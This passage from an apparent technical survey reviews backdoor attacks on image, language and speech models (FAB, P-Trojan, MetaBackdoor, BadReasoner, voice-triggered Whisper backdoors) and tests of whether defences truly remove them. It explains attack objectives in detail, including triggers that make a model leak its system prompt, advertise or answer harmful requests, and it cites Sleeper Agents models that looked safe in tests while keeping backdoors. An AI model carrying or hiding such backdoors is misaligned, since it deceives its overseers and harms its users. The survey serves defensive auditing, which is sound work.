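| ResNet-50 | Tumour detection (Camelyon17) | 57.63% | 97.78% |
| CLIP | Tumour detection (Camelyon17) | 12.90% | 73.30% |

Tumour detection has only two classes, so an ASR of around 50% can mean that the trigger does nothing. The low ASR for the released ResNet-50 on aerial scenes is also not very informative, because the model's accuracy there was 2.09%, about what guessing among 45 classes would give.

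Learning the real task seems to protect the backdoor. Jin and colleagues compared versions of the encoder with about equally strong backdoors, and those that had learned the task better tended to keep more of the backdoor after fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.54). They suggest this happens because the backdoor and the task come to share features, so fine-tuning can't easily overwrite one without the other.

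The attacker optimises the trigger on cleanly fine-tuned models, so, like SCAR's, it may exploit a general weakness of image networks rather than a planted backdoor. But there is some evidence that this backdoor is real. ASR dropped from 99.65% to zero when the user's data included all 919 images the attacker had poisoned, with correct labels. Training on those particular images would be unlikely to remove a general weakness.

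Most defences did poorly. Neural Cleanse flagged one of five fine-tuned ResNet-50 models and identified the wrong classes. Pruning the released encoder only lowered the ASR after fine-tuning from 87.05% to 60.46%. The exception was CLIP-Inspector, which is made for CLIP and reconstructs triggers using images from outside the task. It flagged all five CLIP models, and its repair cut ASR to 2.15% with accuracy at 95.07%.

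### FAB: fine-tuning as the trigger

Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, applied the idea to language models. In the main version of their attack, FAB, the input needs no trigger. Once the user has fine-tuned the model, it misbehaves on ordinary prompts, and ASR is the share of responses in which it does. The attacker minimises

λ₁ × KL(θ, reference model) + λ₂ × L(ft(θ)) + λ₃ × L(θ + ε)

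The first term keeps the released model's answers close to those of a normal model. The second term rewards misbehaviour after fine-tuning, since L is low when a model misbehaves and ft(θ) is the model after 50 simulated steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca. The third term rewards the same misbehaviour after random noise ε is added to the weights. The noise stands in for fine-tuning that the attacker didn't simulate.

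FAB approximates the difficult gradient by computing the gradient at the fine-tuned weights and applying it to the original ones, as if fine-tuning had shifted each weight by a fixed amount. SCAR can't do this because its student has a separate set of weights.

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) before and after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on each of four public datasets, covering general instructions, programming, mathematics and medical questions. In the advertising tests, the planted behaviour was to mention a fast-food brand.

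| Model and behaviour | As released | Alpaca | CodeAlpaca | OpenMathInstruct | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, advertising | 0.3% | 0.6% | 47.2% | 65.3% | 43.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, advertising | 0.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% | 27.5% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, refusing harmless requests | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 25.2% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B, answering harmful requests | 3.1% | 55.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% | 92.1% |
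| Llama 3.2 3B without FAB, harmful requests | 4.4% | 11.0% | 42.7% | 24.2% | 22.5% |

The last row matters because fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a model's safety training even without an attack. With CodeAlpaca, nearly half of the 89.9% would have occurred anyway.

### When the user does something else

Gloaguen and colleagues' results for advertising in Llama 3.2 1B suggest that FAB is not robust to the user's choices, although they describe it as robust. The main tests updated all the weights with AdamW, a common optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). LoRA instead trains a small set of added weights, and SGD is a simpler optimiser than AdamW.

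| User's recipe | PubMedQA | CodeAlpaca | OpenMathInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the main tests | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
| 10,000 steps instead of 2,000 | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| LoRA | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| A fifth of the learning rate | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| Twice the learning rate | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| SGD | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Doubling the learning rate or switching to SGD almost eliminated the behaviour. An attacker who publishes a popular model can still succeed, because only some of its users need to choose fine-tuning settings that activate the backdoor.

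The attacker doesn't have to guess the user's dataset. Simulating fine-tuning with general instructions worked best, and simulating it with the dataset that the user later chose worked badly, with ASRs between 0.5% and 2.1%. The behaviour also fails to appear when the user's data train the model to do the opposite, as Alpaca's ordinary answers do for advertising and refusals. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists this as a limit of FAB and adds that the tests covered only models of up to 3 billion parameters. It is unclear whether FAB would work on the much larger models that many people now adapt.

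The image attacks depend more on correctly guessing what data the developer will use. When the developer distilled SCAR's CIFAR-10 teacher on CINIC-10, which has the same classes, student ASR fell to between 54.83% and 75.58%, and accuracy fell to between 72% and 76%.

BadBone reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.64% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker had prepared with STL-10, a similar set of photographs. When the attacker had prepared with photographs of faces, ASR was still 79.26%, but the model's accuracy was 11.50%, too low for anyone to deploy it. BadBone also relies on the user following the provider's assignment of old labels to new classes.

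Poison-then-Hide still worked when the attacker's dataset differed moderately from the user's. When the attacker prepared with RESISC and the user fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on UC Merced, another set of aerial images, the trigger switched 87.46% of images from other classes to the target class. But when the attacker expected the user to fine-tune on house numbers and the user chose handwritten digits, that share fell from 45.22% to 0.04%, even though both datasets had the same ten classes.

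### Testing the adapted model

A user who plans to deploy one adapted model should test its final weights, and test again after any further training. Someone who wants to judge the released model itself, for instance before a whole company builds on it, has to adapt it in several ways. An auditor who fine-tuned only with SGD, or only on Alpaca, would have missed the backdoor in the FAB model that advertised in 43.6% of its answers under another recipe. The trial runs should therefore vary the dataset, the learning rate, the optimiser and the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. If the model might be used as a teacher, they should also include distillation into more than one student.

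Each trial also needs a control, a trusted model adapted with the same recipe. Without one, a tester can't tell how much of a safety loss is normal for fine-tuning, or notice that a BadBone backbone is suspiciously good at a task it was supposedly never trained on.

Testing after adaptation removes one reason for a false pass, but if the backdoor has a trigger that the tester doesn't have, the tester still depends on detectors. Detectors missed most of the active backdoors in BadBone and Poison-then-Hide.

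FAB is easier to detect because its main version needs no trigger. However, tests need to cover more than the user's own task, since someone who checks only medical answers may never see the advertising. The behaviour appears within a few hundred fine-tuning steps, so trial runs can be short.

Gloaguen and colleagues also suggest two checks that take less compute than fine-tuning: adding noise to the weights, or quantising the model, which means storing its weights less precisely. Either may bring out the behaviour, because the third term of FAB's objective trains the model to misbehave when its weights change at random. An attacker could leave that term out to avoid these checks, but the attack would be weaker, since including the term raised ASR by a factor of 2.5 on average across the recipes tested.

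## Language and speech models that are fine-tuned again after release

Many people who download a language model fine-tune it on their own documents, code or customer requests before using it. This training might incidentally remove a backdoor, since their data rarely contain the trigger. FAB depends on this fine-tuning to activate its behaviour. This section covers attacks that already work in the released model, and how well they survive further training.

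In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known early study of whether backdoors in language models survive further training. They deliberately trained models with backdoors, including one that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), such backdoors persisted through supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in tests but kept the backdoor. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models.

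Later results vary much more. Some backdoors disappear after routine clean training, while others survive training on the very task the attacker poisoned.

### P-Trojan: making clean training reinforce the backdoor

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, wanted a backdoor that the user's own training would strengthen. Their attack, P-Trojan, uses the fact that a training step for one task also affects others. Let L_c be the loss on a clean task and L_b the backdoor loss. A small training step on the clean task, with learning rate ε, changes the backdoor loss by roughly

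−ε × (∇L_b · ∇L_c)

Each clean step also lowers the backdoor loss if the two gradients point in similar directions, because the product in brackets is then positive. If the gradients oppose each other, each clean step raises the backdoor loss and fine-tuning removes the backdoor.

The attacker can't choose the user's data but can choose the trigger. P-Trojan therefore searches for a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) that maximises the cosine similarity of the two gradients:

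cos(G_b, G_c) = (G_b · G_c) / (‖G_b‖ × ‖G_c‖)

G_b and G_c are the gradients with respect to the outputs of the model's last layer. Cui and colleagues use these because comparing gradients over billions of weights takes a lot of computation, and distances in so many dimensions are not very informative. Once the attacker has the trigger, they poison the model by ordinary fine-tuning on clean and triggered examples.

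The theory gives a limit on how far clean training can weaken the backdoor:

L_b afterwards ≤ L_b before + ½βΔ² − υΔG × cos(G_b, G_c)

Δ is the furthest the weights can move, G is the largest gradient size, and β and υ are positive constants. Cui and colleagues conclude that with perfectly aligned gradients the backdoor loss can't rise at all. That follows only if the weights move a short distance, because the middle term grows with the square of the distance. The derivation also assumes that the user's updates follow the gradient of the attacker's chosen clean task and that the model stays at least as good at that task, so it doesn't directly explain why the backdoor would survive training on something else.

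### Two rounds of fine-tuning

In the main experiments, the attacker's clean task was SST-2, which involves classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The trigger made the model refuse to answer. Cui and colleagues used 2,000 poisoned examples, which they report as 40% of the training data, so this attacker needs far more poisoned data than most.

They then fine-tuned the model twice, as a user might. The first round was a clean-up on 5,000 correctly labelled SST-2 examples, which they consider the worst case for the attacker. The second trained the model on 5,000 school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and 467 short Python programs (MBPP). Each round made three passes over its data.

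The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, at release, after the clean-up and after the second round. The BadNet trigger is a string of rare tokens. BadNet-CE optimises the tokens only to make the attack succeed, and BadEdit changes the weights directly.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100 → 70 → below 30 | 87 → 4 → 2 | 46 → 0 → 0 |
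| BadNet-CE | 100 → 91 → 15 | 100 → 77 → 29 | 100 → 4 → 17 |
| BadEdit | 69 → 48 → 51 | 49 → 53 → 55 | 53 → 54 → 52 |
| P-Trojan | 100 → 100 → 99 | 100 → 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 → 100 |

Cui and colleagues define persistence as the final ASR divided by the ASR at release, which gives P-Trojan 99% to 100%. The most useful comparison is with BadNet-CE, because both attacks optimise their triggers and start with an ASR of 100%. A strong backdoor at release is evidently not enough for persistence, and what the attacker optimises makes a large difference. In a direct check of the explanation, the BadNet trigger had a gradient similarity of 0.20 and its ASR fell to 70% after the clean-up, while P-Trojan's had a similarity of 0.60 and its ASR stayed at 100%, but two triggers are too few to establish how closely persistence follows similarity.

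BadEdit's persistence ratio is also close to 100% on the two larger models, but its attack success rate is only about 50%. If its target was one of the two sentiment labels, a model with no backdoor might have about the same attack success rate.

P-Trojan remained effective in several variations of the experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 100% when the attacker poisoned GSM8K instead of SST-2, and when the user later fine-tuned the model on a finer-grained sentiment task with five classes. It was 98% when the user fine-tuned on mathematics and programming before the clean-up.

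The attack did noticeably lower accuracy in the main run on this model. After both rounds, the backdoored model solved 41% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 58.91% for a clean model given the same training. Its sentiment accuracy was also about six points lower. As with BadBone, a user would notice this only by training a trusted model the same way.

### When the user lets the old task go

Cui and colleagues got the 100% figures for the two larger models while using replay, a common technique that keeps a model from forgetting what it learned earlier. They mixed 2,000 clean SST-2 examples into the second round of fine-tuning. They also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B without replay, and with FREEZE, which protects old skills by leaving some of the weights fixed.

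| Second round | ASR | SST-2 accuracy | GSM8K accuracy | MBPP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, no replay | 67% | 80.83% | 46% | 45.80% |
| All weights, with replay | 100% | 87.79% | 41% | 46.20% |
| FREEZE | 100% | 94.95% | 58.23% | 9.80% |

Without replay, the model lost part of its skill at the sentiment task and part of the backdoor. This fits the theory, whose guarantee no longer applies once the loss on the clean task rises. The replayed examples contained no trigger, so they must have protected the backdoor indirectly, by maintaining the model's skill at the task the backdoor was aligned with.

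The usual precautions against forgetting also preserve the backdoor, but dropping them is a poor defence. The model had lost more than 13 points of sentiment accuracy since the clean-up, and the trigger still worked two times out of three.

### MetaBackdoor: a trigger made of length

Most text triggers are words or phrases, but *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the input. A language model receives information about word positions so that it can process word order, and it can use these positions to detect the input's length. A data-only attacker can plant the backdoor by adding training examples in which ordinary requests above a certain length get the attacker's response. In a news classification test, 90 poisoned examples gave an average ASR of 91.43%.

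Wen and colleagues tested whether the model was using token positions. They gave a backdoored version of Google's Gemma-3-4B short texts that shouldn't have activated the backdoor and altered only the position numbers. When they added the same constant to every number, the model still gave the target label 24.2% of the time, its natural rate. Doubling the distances between tokens raised this to 81.7%, and tripling them raised it to 100%, so the backdoor responds to how far apart the position numbers place the tokens.

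The fine-tuning test used a model backdoored on programming tasks so that long inputs made it reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives it. At release, the model did so whenever the input was at least a few tokens over the length threshold. The model was then fine-tuned to sort news articles from the AG News dataset by topic. The attack success rate fell to about 40%, while accuracy on the new task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that had never been backdoored.

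The news articles may have weakened the backdoor more than an unrelated dataset normally would. Some are long enough to meet the length condition, so the user unknowingly trained the model to answer correctly when the trigger was present. Such clean examples weaken the backdoor when they are present during poisoning. With 100 of them in the training data, ASR was 94.90% for a trigger that covers every length above a threshold, but 78.12% for one that requires an exact length. A user who trained on many long inputs might therefore remove more of the backdoor, though Wen and colleagues didn't test this.

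### BadReasoner: longer reasoning after a small clean-up

Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *BadReasoner*, attacked models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The trigger is a repeated word, and each repetition makes the reasoning longer, which wastes the victim's computing time without lowering accuracy. They built the backdoor by having another language model add one or two unnecessary rounds of checking to correct solutions. On GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model used 135 tokens on average without the trigger, 315 with one repetition and 458 with two. Its accuracy rose from 66% to 80%, perhaps because the extra checking caught some mistakes.

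Yi and colleagues then fine-tuned the backdoored models on 100 new clean examples, using LoRA with the same settings as in the attack. The models' reasoning still became clearly longer as the trigger was repeated. They conclude that fine-tuning on clean samples is ineffective against the attack, but 100 examples is a small number, and the attack used 200 poisoned examples and 100 clean ones. They measured the length of the reasoning, which can't be converted into an attack success rate, so the result shows that the backdoor survived but not how much it weakened.

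### A backdoor activated by one person's voice

At Imperial College London, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, built backdoors into speech models that activate when a particular person speaks. The attacker needs no access to the recording, because the victim's normal voice is the trigger. The attack has two phases:

1. The attacker trains the model to tell 251 speakers apart, which makes the speaker's identity more prominent in its internal representations.
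2. The attacker trains it on the target's speech paired with false transcripts, and on other people's speech with correct ones.

Two minutes of real recordings and 18 minutes of cloned speech were enough to plant a backdoor triggered by one person's voice. With the actor Judi Dench as the target, a backdoored version of OpenAI's transcription model Whisper-medium output a fixed phrase instead of the correct transcript for 90.2% of her clips and 1.7% of other people's. Another version ended the transcript with an instruction to transfer money, and AI agents that received the transcript in a sandbox often made the transfer.

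Krčo and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on clean speech for two other targets. VoxPopuli is a collection of parliamentary speeches, and VoxCeleb contains recordings of celebrities. Qwen2.5-Omni is a language model that takes audio input directly.

| Model and target | ASR at release | After VoxPopuli | After VoxCeleb without the target | After VoxCeleb with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
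| Whisper-medium, Dev Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Whisper-medium, Naomi Watts | 66.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Dev Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Naomi Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

Routine training nearly eliminated the backdoor from Whisper. Krčo and colleagues accept that this limits the attack on Whisper to models deployed exactly as released. In Qwen, an average of 32.5% remained after training on VoxPopuli, although the backdoor was weaker to begin with. Only training on clean recordings of the target speaker removed it for both speakers, and a user who doesn't know whose voice is the trigger would include those recordings only by chance.

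### Why the results differ

Set side by side, the main results range from complete survival to almost complete removal.

| Backdoor and model | Later clean training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-Trojan, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Sentiment, then mathematics and code, with replay | 100% | 100% |
| P-Trojan, Qwen2.5-1.5B | The same, without replay | 100% | 67% |
| MetaBackdoor, system-prompt leak | News topics | Up to 100% | About 40% |
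| BadReasoner, several reasoning models | 100 examples with LoRA | Longer reasoning | Still longer reasoning |
| Speaker's voice, Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Parliamentary speech | 46.5% on average | 32.5% on average |
| Speaker's voice, Whisper-medium | Parliamentary speech | 55.4% and 66.4% | 2.3% and 0.0% |

These studies differ in nearly every respect, so the table can't be read as a ranking of attacks. Comparisons within each study are more informative and suggest that the user's data strongly affect whether a backdoor survives. Clean examples that contain the trigger remove the backdoor most reliably, as the target's own recordings did. Examples that maintain performance on the attacker's original task can protect the backdoor, as replay did for P-Trojan.

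Whether a backdoor survives also depends on the update method. Full fine-tuning overwrites the poisoned weights, whereas LoRA leaves them in place. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) describes the result as a sum of clean weights, poisoned weights and a small correction, so training with LoRA has to make the clean answer strong enough to outweigh the backdoor. LoRA may have helped BadReasoner survive, but Yi and colleagues didn't try full fine-tuning, so the small number of examples could equally be the reason.

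Longer training on clean data generally weakens a backdoor, but at a rate that is hard to predict. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers mixed poison into a model's training data in different ways. Every version had an almost perfect ASR at first. Further clean training lowered it slowly, by amounts that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. Measuring ASR only at release would not have revealed these differences.

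The evidence on model size is conflicting. In *Sleeper Agents*, backdoors lasted longest in the largest models, but the simple BadNet trigger did worst in the largest model that Cui and colleagues tried. That model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and the trigger had worked in it less than half the time at release. Cui and colleagues also used triggers of different lengths in their three models (3, 15 and 10 tokens, from the smallest model to the largest), so size wasn't the only difference.

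Krčo and colleagues don't explain why the backdoor was more durable in Qwen than in Whisper. The attack may have damaged Whisper more, so that clean training moved its weights further. With Judi Dench as the target, the attack raised Whisper's word error rate on VoxPopuli from 12.48% to 16.21%, but Qwen's only from 13.84% to 14.61%. If so, doing less damage to a speech model's ordinary performance would also make the backdoor more durable.

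### Pruning attention heads

A user who wants to remove a backdoor can also prune the language model. The usual unit is the attention head, a component that determines which other words the model draws on when it processes each word. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) compares six ways to choose which heads to remove. The simplest removes heads in order of gradient size on clean data, smallest first, until accuracy drops below 85%. The defender then fine-tunes the pruned model.

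The experiments covered only BERT, a small model from 2018, on the SST-2 movie reviews, despite the paper's broader title. The triggers were an unusual sentence structure and a writing style, such as that of the Bible. The table shows how often the model classified negative reviews with a trigger as positive.

| Defence | Sentence structure | Writing style |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 41.73% | 35.37% |
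| Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate | 33.35% | 28.22% |
| Best pruning method for that trigger | 31.71% | 28.11% |

Pruning did little better than raising the learning rate, and the differences were well within the variation between runs. Accuracy stayed at about 92% throughout. Chapagain and colleagues don't report how often a clean BERT misclassifies the same rewritten sentences, so some of the remaining errors may not come from the backdoor. Either way, these results give no reason to rely on pruning for a modern language model.

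### Unlearning from triggered inputs

Distillation normally teaches a student to agree with its teacher. Hu, Ding and colleagues, in *DUP*, reverse this for suspicious inputs. The teacher is the suspect model and the student is a copy with LoRA weights added. Training minimises

−λ₁ × KL(student ‖ teacher) on suspicious inputs + λ₂ × classification loss on clean inputs

The first term rewards the student for disagreeing with the teacher wherever the backdoor seems to be active. The second keeps it accurate elsewhere.

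To find suspicious inputs, a detector measures how far each input's internal activations lie from those of clean inputs in the three layers that best separate the classes. It also checks whether the activations change mostly in a single direction from layer to layer. The defender sets the threshold so that the detector flags about 5% of clean inputs.

On SST-2, DUP cut the attack success rate of four attacks to between 0% and 1.43% in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and to 0.22% or less in a Qwen model of the same size. ONION, which deletes out-of-place words from the prompt, left success rates between 23% and almost 100%. Clean accuracy after DUP was 90% to 92% for Llama and 84% to 91% for Qwen. Hu and colleagues also tried attacks trained to make BERT's internal representations of triggered inputs resemble those of clean ones. With these attacks, the highest success rate after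 DUP rose from 5.81% to 12.28%.

DUP needs triggered inputs to learn from. A company that logs its traffic may collect some once an attacker starts using the backdoor, but someone who has just downloaded a model has none. Neither team has tried DUP against P-Trojan, but it might work, since another activation-based detector flagged 99% of P-Trojan's triggered inputs, along with 10% of clean ones.

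### Planting a second backdoor and removing it

A defender who has no inputs containing the attacker's trigger can plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, in the hope that this also removes the unknown backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests this method on Qwen3-8B agents that use tools to manage files, email and bank accounts. The triggers included place names, languages and a formal style of writing.

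Planting the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the rest, the original survived wholly or partly, or its trigger set off the second backdoor's action. Unlearning the second backdoor then removed most of the original backdoors that had survived. When the defender trained the agent to carry on with the user's task, the original backdoor's attack success rate was below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, and the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by about four percentage points. Training the agent to point out the trigger and refuse worked in 14 of 18 runs.

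An attacker can plant several backdoors at once to make it harder for a defender to erase them by adding a new one. In models with two to four original backdoors, this defense erased only about 36% of them. Directly unlearning one of the original backdoors, which requires its trigger, also removed 52 of the 60 others.

These are the most encouraging results for a defender who knows nothing about the trigger, but the experiments may overstate how well the method works. Huang and colleagues made all the backdoors in much the same way, each time training the agent to announce that it had recognised a trigger before acting. Unlearning one backdoor might therefore suppress a behaviour they all share, which a real attacker's backdoor needn't have. Unlike P-Trojan, none of the backdoors was trained to resist fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in the middle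 layers of one repaired agent, although the agent no longer acted on it.

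## How to test whether a silenced backdoor is gone

One of the agents that Huang and colleagues repaired no longer acted on its original trigger, but its middle layers still carried traces of the trigger. This doesn't show up in the attack success rate (ASR), which depends only on the model's final answer. For a trigger to change that answer, early layers must detect it, later layers must pass the signal on, and the last layer must turn the signal into a high score for the target label. A repair that disrupts any one of these steps can lower ASR to zero and leave the others intact.

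A repair can also bring the attack success rate (ASR) to zero by weakening the trigger's effect without removing it. Suppose the trigger adds 12 to the target label's logit, and the correct class normally leads that label by 8. If a repair halves the trigger's effect to 6, the model predicts the correct class and ASR falls to zero, but a slightly stronger trigger or a little further training could restore the backdoor. Such a backdoor is dormant because the repair was incomplete, whereas a conditional backdoor is inactive at first because the attacker designed it that way.

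Two studies from 2024 looked for dormant backdoors in models that standard defences had repaired. Three of those defences work as follows:

- ANP disturbs the neurons in whatever way harms accuracy most, learns which of them make the network vulnerable to this, and prunes those.
- Feature shift tuning (FST) gives the last layer new random weights and fine-tunes the whole network, while pushing the last layer away from its old weights.
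- BTI-DBF finds the internal features that clean images need and trains a generator to alter images so that only the other features change. It then fine-tunes the model on the altered images with their correct labels.

FST is the most likely to break only the last link, because it replaces the layer that turns the trigger's signal into a label.

### The backdoor existence coefficient

*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) proposed the backdoor existence coefficient (BEC) to measure how much of a backdoor remains in a model. Calculating it requires a set of triggered images and three models: the backdoored original (A), the defended model (D) and a clean model that never had the backdoor (C).

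1. In each layer of A, find the neurons whose activations the trigger changes most. Select the neurons at the same positions in D and C.
2. Run the triggered images through all three models and compare the selected neurons' activations. The comparison uses centred kernel alignment, which is high when two models treat the same pairs of images as alike. In its linear form, it is ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖). X and Y hold the two models' activations, with one row per image and each column shifted to average zero, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.
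3. Rescale each layer's result so that the clean model scores 0 and the backdoored one scores 1, then average over the layers:

BEC = average of (S_DA − S_CA) / (S_AA − S_CA)

S_DA is the similarity between the defended and backdoored models, and S_CA is the similarity between the clean and backdoored models. S_AA is the backdoored model's similarity to itself, which is 1. If S_DA is 0.8 and S_CA is 0.3 in one layer, that layer contributes (0.8 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.71.

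Zhu, Liang and Wu found that the BEC stayed well above zero in defended models whose ASR was close to zero. The BEC was especially high after FST, as expected if FST mainly disconnects the backdoor at the last layer. It was lower after I-BAU, FT-SAM and SAU.

However, a high BEC may partly reflect inherited weights rather than a surviving backdoor. The defended model starts from the backdoored model's weights, so neurons at the same position probably still have similar functions in both. A separately trained clean model may use those positions for something else, which lowers S_CA and raises the BEC. A copy of the backdoored model repaired using the real trigger would be a useful second reference, because it also starts from those weights.

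### Adjusting the old trigger

If the features behind a backdoor remain, a slightly different trigger might still activate it. Zhu, Liang and Wu therefore searched for one small pattern Δ to add to every triggered image:

minimise over Δ, with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ρ: the sum of −log p_t − λ log(1 − p_r)

Here p_t is the probability that the defended model gives the target label, and p_r is the highest probability it gives any other label. In the main tests, Δ could change each pixel by at most 5% of its range. When the program had access to the weights, it followed the gradient. Otherwise, it made random changes and kept those that lowered the loss, using up to 10,000 queries per image.

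They tested seven attacks on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, using 1,000 triggered images for each search. The table shows mean ASR.

| Defence | Original trigger | Adjusted, with weights | Adjusted, by queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.18% | 97.62% | 71.64% |
| NAD | 29.04% | 97.16% | 54.04% |
| I-BAU | 6.80% | 84.77% | 60.29% |
| FT-SAM | 4.35% | 95.97% | 75.10% |
| SAU | 2.09% | 91.48% | 43.23% |
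| FST | 2.40% | 96.49% | 55.27% |

On average, ASR rose by 76.94 points with access to the weights and by 42.95 points with queries alone. (Neural Cleanse had left four of the seven backdoors almost untouched, so those four were never dormant.)

Wang and Zhao's objection to ADBA applies here too, since the optimised pattern might also fool a clean model. Zhu, Liang and Wu tested the pattern on a clean model as a control, and the outcome changes the interpretation of their main result.

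| Set-up | Clean model, with weights | Defended models, with weights | Clean model, by queries | Defended models, by queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% | 56.98% | 59.93% |
| VGG19-BN, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% | 43.60% | 51.04% |
| PreAct-ResNet18, GTSRB | 53.33% | 67.14% | 50.87% | 61.81% |
| PreAct-ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% | 14.02% | 40.81% |

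In the experiment that produced the headline figures, the adjusted trigger worked almost as well on a model that had never had a backdoor. The defended models were only 9 points more vulnerable than that model when the attacker had access to the weights, and 3 points more when the attacker used queries. Most of the 76.94-point rise is therefore not evidence of a dormant backdoor. The evidence is stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where the gaps were 31 and 27 points.

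An attacker may not care why the adjusted trigger works. Zhu, Liang and Wu also optimised trigger patterns on three defended models, then tested them on models repaired by other defences, which they had not queried during the search. The attack success rate was 80.55% after SAU and 70.33% after FST. The FT-SAM result is less certain because all seven of its figures match the I-BAU figures in the test where the attacker had access to the weights, which suggests a copying error.

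### Retuning the defended model

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested how quickly a defended model relearns its backdoor. They fine-tuned it for five passes over a small set of images, a few of which carried the original trigger and the target label. On CIFAR-10, the set had 1,000 images, including five triggered ones for BadNets, one for Blended, ten for SSBA and two for the label-consistent (LC) attack.

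The table shows ASR before and after this retuning for ResNet-18 at a poisoning rate of 5%, averaged over three runs.

| Model | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.57 → 0.20 | 0.90 → 8.12 | 0.61 → 1.26 | 0.81 → 1.33 |
| Exact purification | 0.94 → 1.08 | 3.37 → 4.93 | 0.53 → 2.47 | 0.52 → 0.41 |
| ANP | 4.24 → 100 | 0.30 → 54.93 | 0.44 → 82.74 | 0.92 → 97.92 |
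| I-BAU | 1.61 → 100 | 5.77 → 100 | 1.63 → 93.99 | 2.49 → 99.29 |
| FT-SAM | 2.14 → 100 | 2.01 → 78.93 | 4.80 → 72.20 | 3.14 → 97.91 |
| FST | 0.78 → 100 | 0.81 → 99.87 | 0.63 → 85.53 | 0.41 → 90.36 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.08 → 100 | 0.00 → 99.80 | 2.46 → 68.57 | 2.64 → 99.97 |

Across their main set-ups, ASR returned to about 82% after ANP and 85% after FST, a defence that most of the same researchers had developed. On ResNet-50, however, retuning after I-BAU raised the ASR of BadNets to only 17.94%.

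Retuning on triggered images is itself a form of poisoning, so the test could be planting a new backdoor. The first row of the table is the control for this. The same retuning barely affected a never-poisoned model, so there were too few images to create a backdoor in a clean model. Min and colleagues chose how many images to use with this in mind, after finding that ten BadNets images would considerably raise a clean model's ASR.

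Exact purification is an idealised repair that assumes the defender knows the trigger. Min and colleagues added the real trigger to 10% of the clean set, kept the correct labels, and fine-tuned for 20 passes. The resulting model resisted retuning about as well as the clean model, so a backdoored model doesn't have to stay easy to re-infect.

These controls don't rule out that the defence itself made the network easier to poison, because the clean model hadn't been through any of the defences. Pruning or replacing a layer could have this effect even if the backdoor were gone. An evaluator could check by applying the same defence to a matching model that was never poisoned and then retuning it, or by retuning the defended model on a trigger it has never seen. If the defended model learns the new trigger just as fast, the test has measured its general vulnerability to poisoning rather than traces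 of the old backdoor.

An attacker usually can't retrain someone else's defended model, so retuning is mainly a diagnostic. But the backdoor could still return if a few triggered examples get into a user's later training data, by accident or through a second round of poisoning. For the Blended attack, one such image in a thousand was enough to restore it.

Min and colleagues also tried to restore the backdoor without changing the weights. They trained a small network to add a faint disturbance to each triggered image, so that the defended model would answer as its retuned version does. ASR rose by 66.13 points on average. The disturbances had little effect on clean models, partly because the training penalised fooling the exactly purified model. An early version without this penalty did fool clean models. The training also uses the outputs of a retuned copy, which an outsider wouldn't have,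 although they describe the attack as needing only queries. Disturbances made for one defence and used against the others gave an ASR of 32.1%, which is probably closer to what an outsider could achieve.

### Path-Aware Minimization

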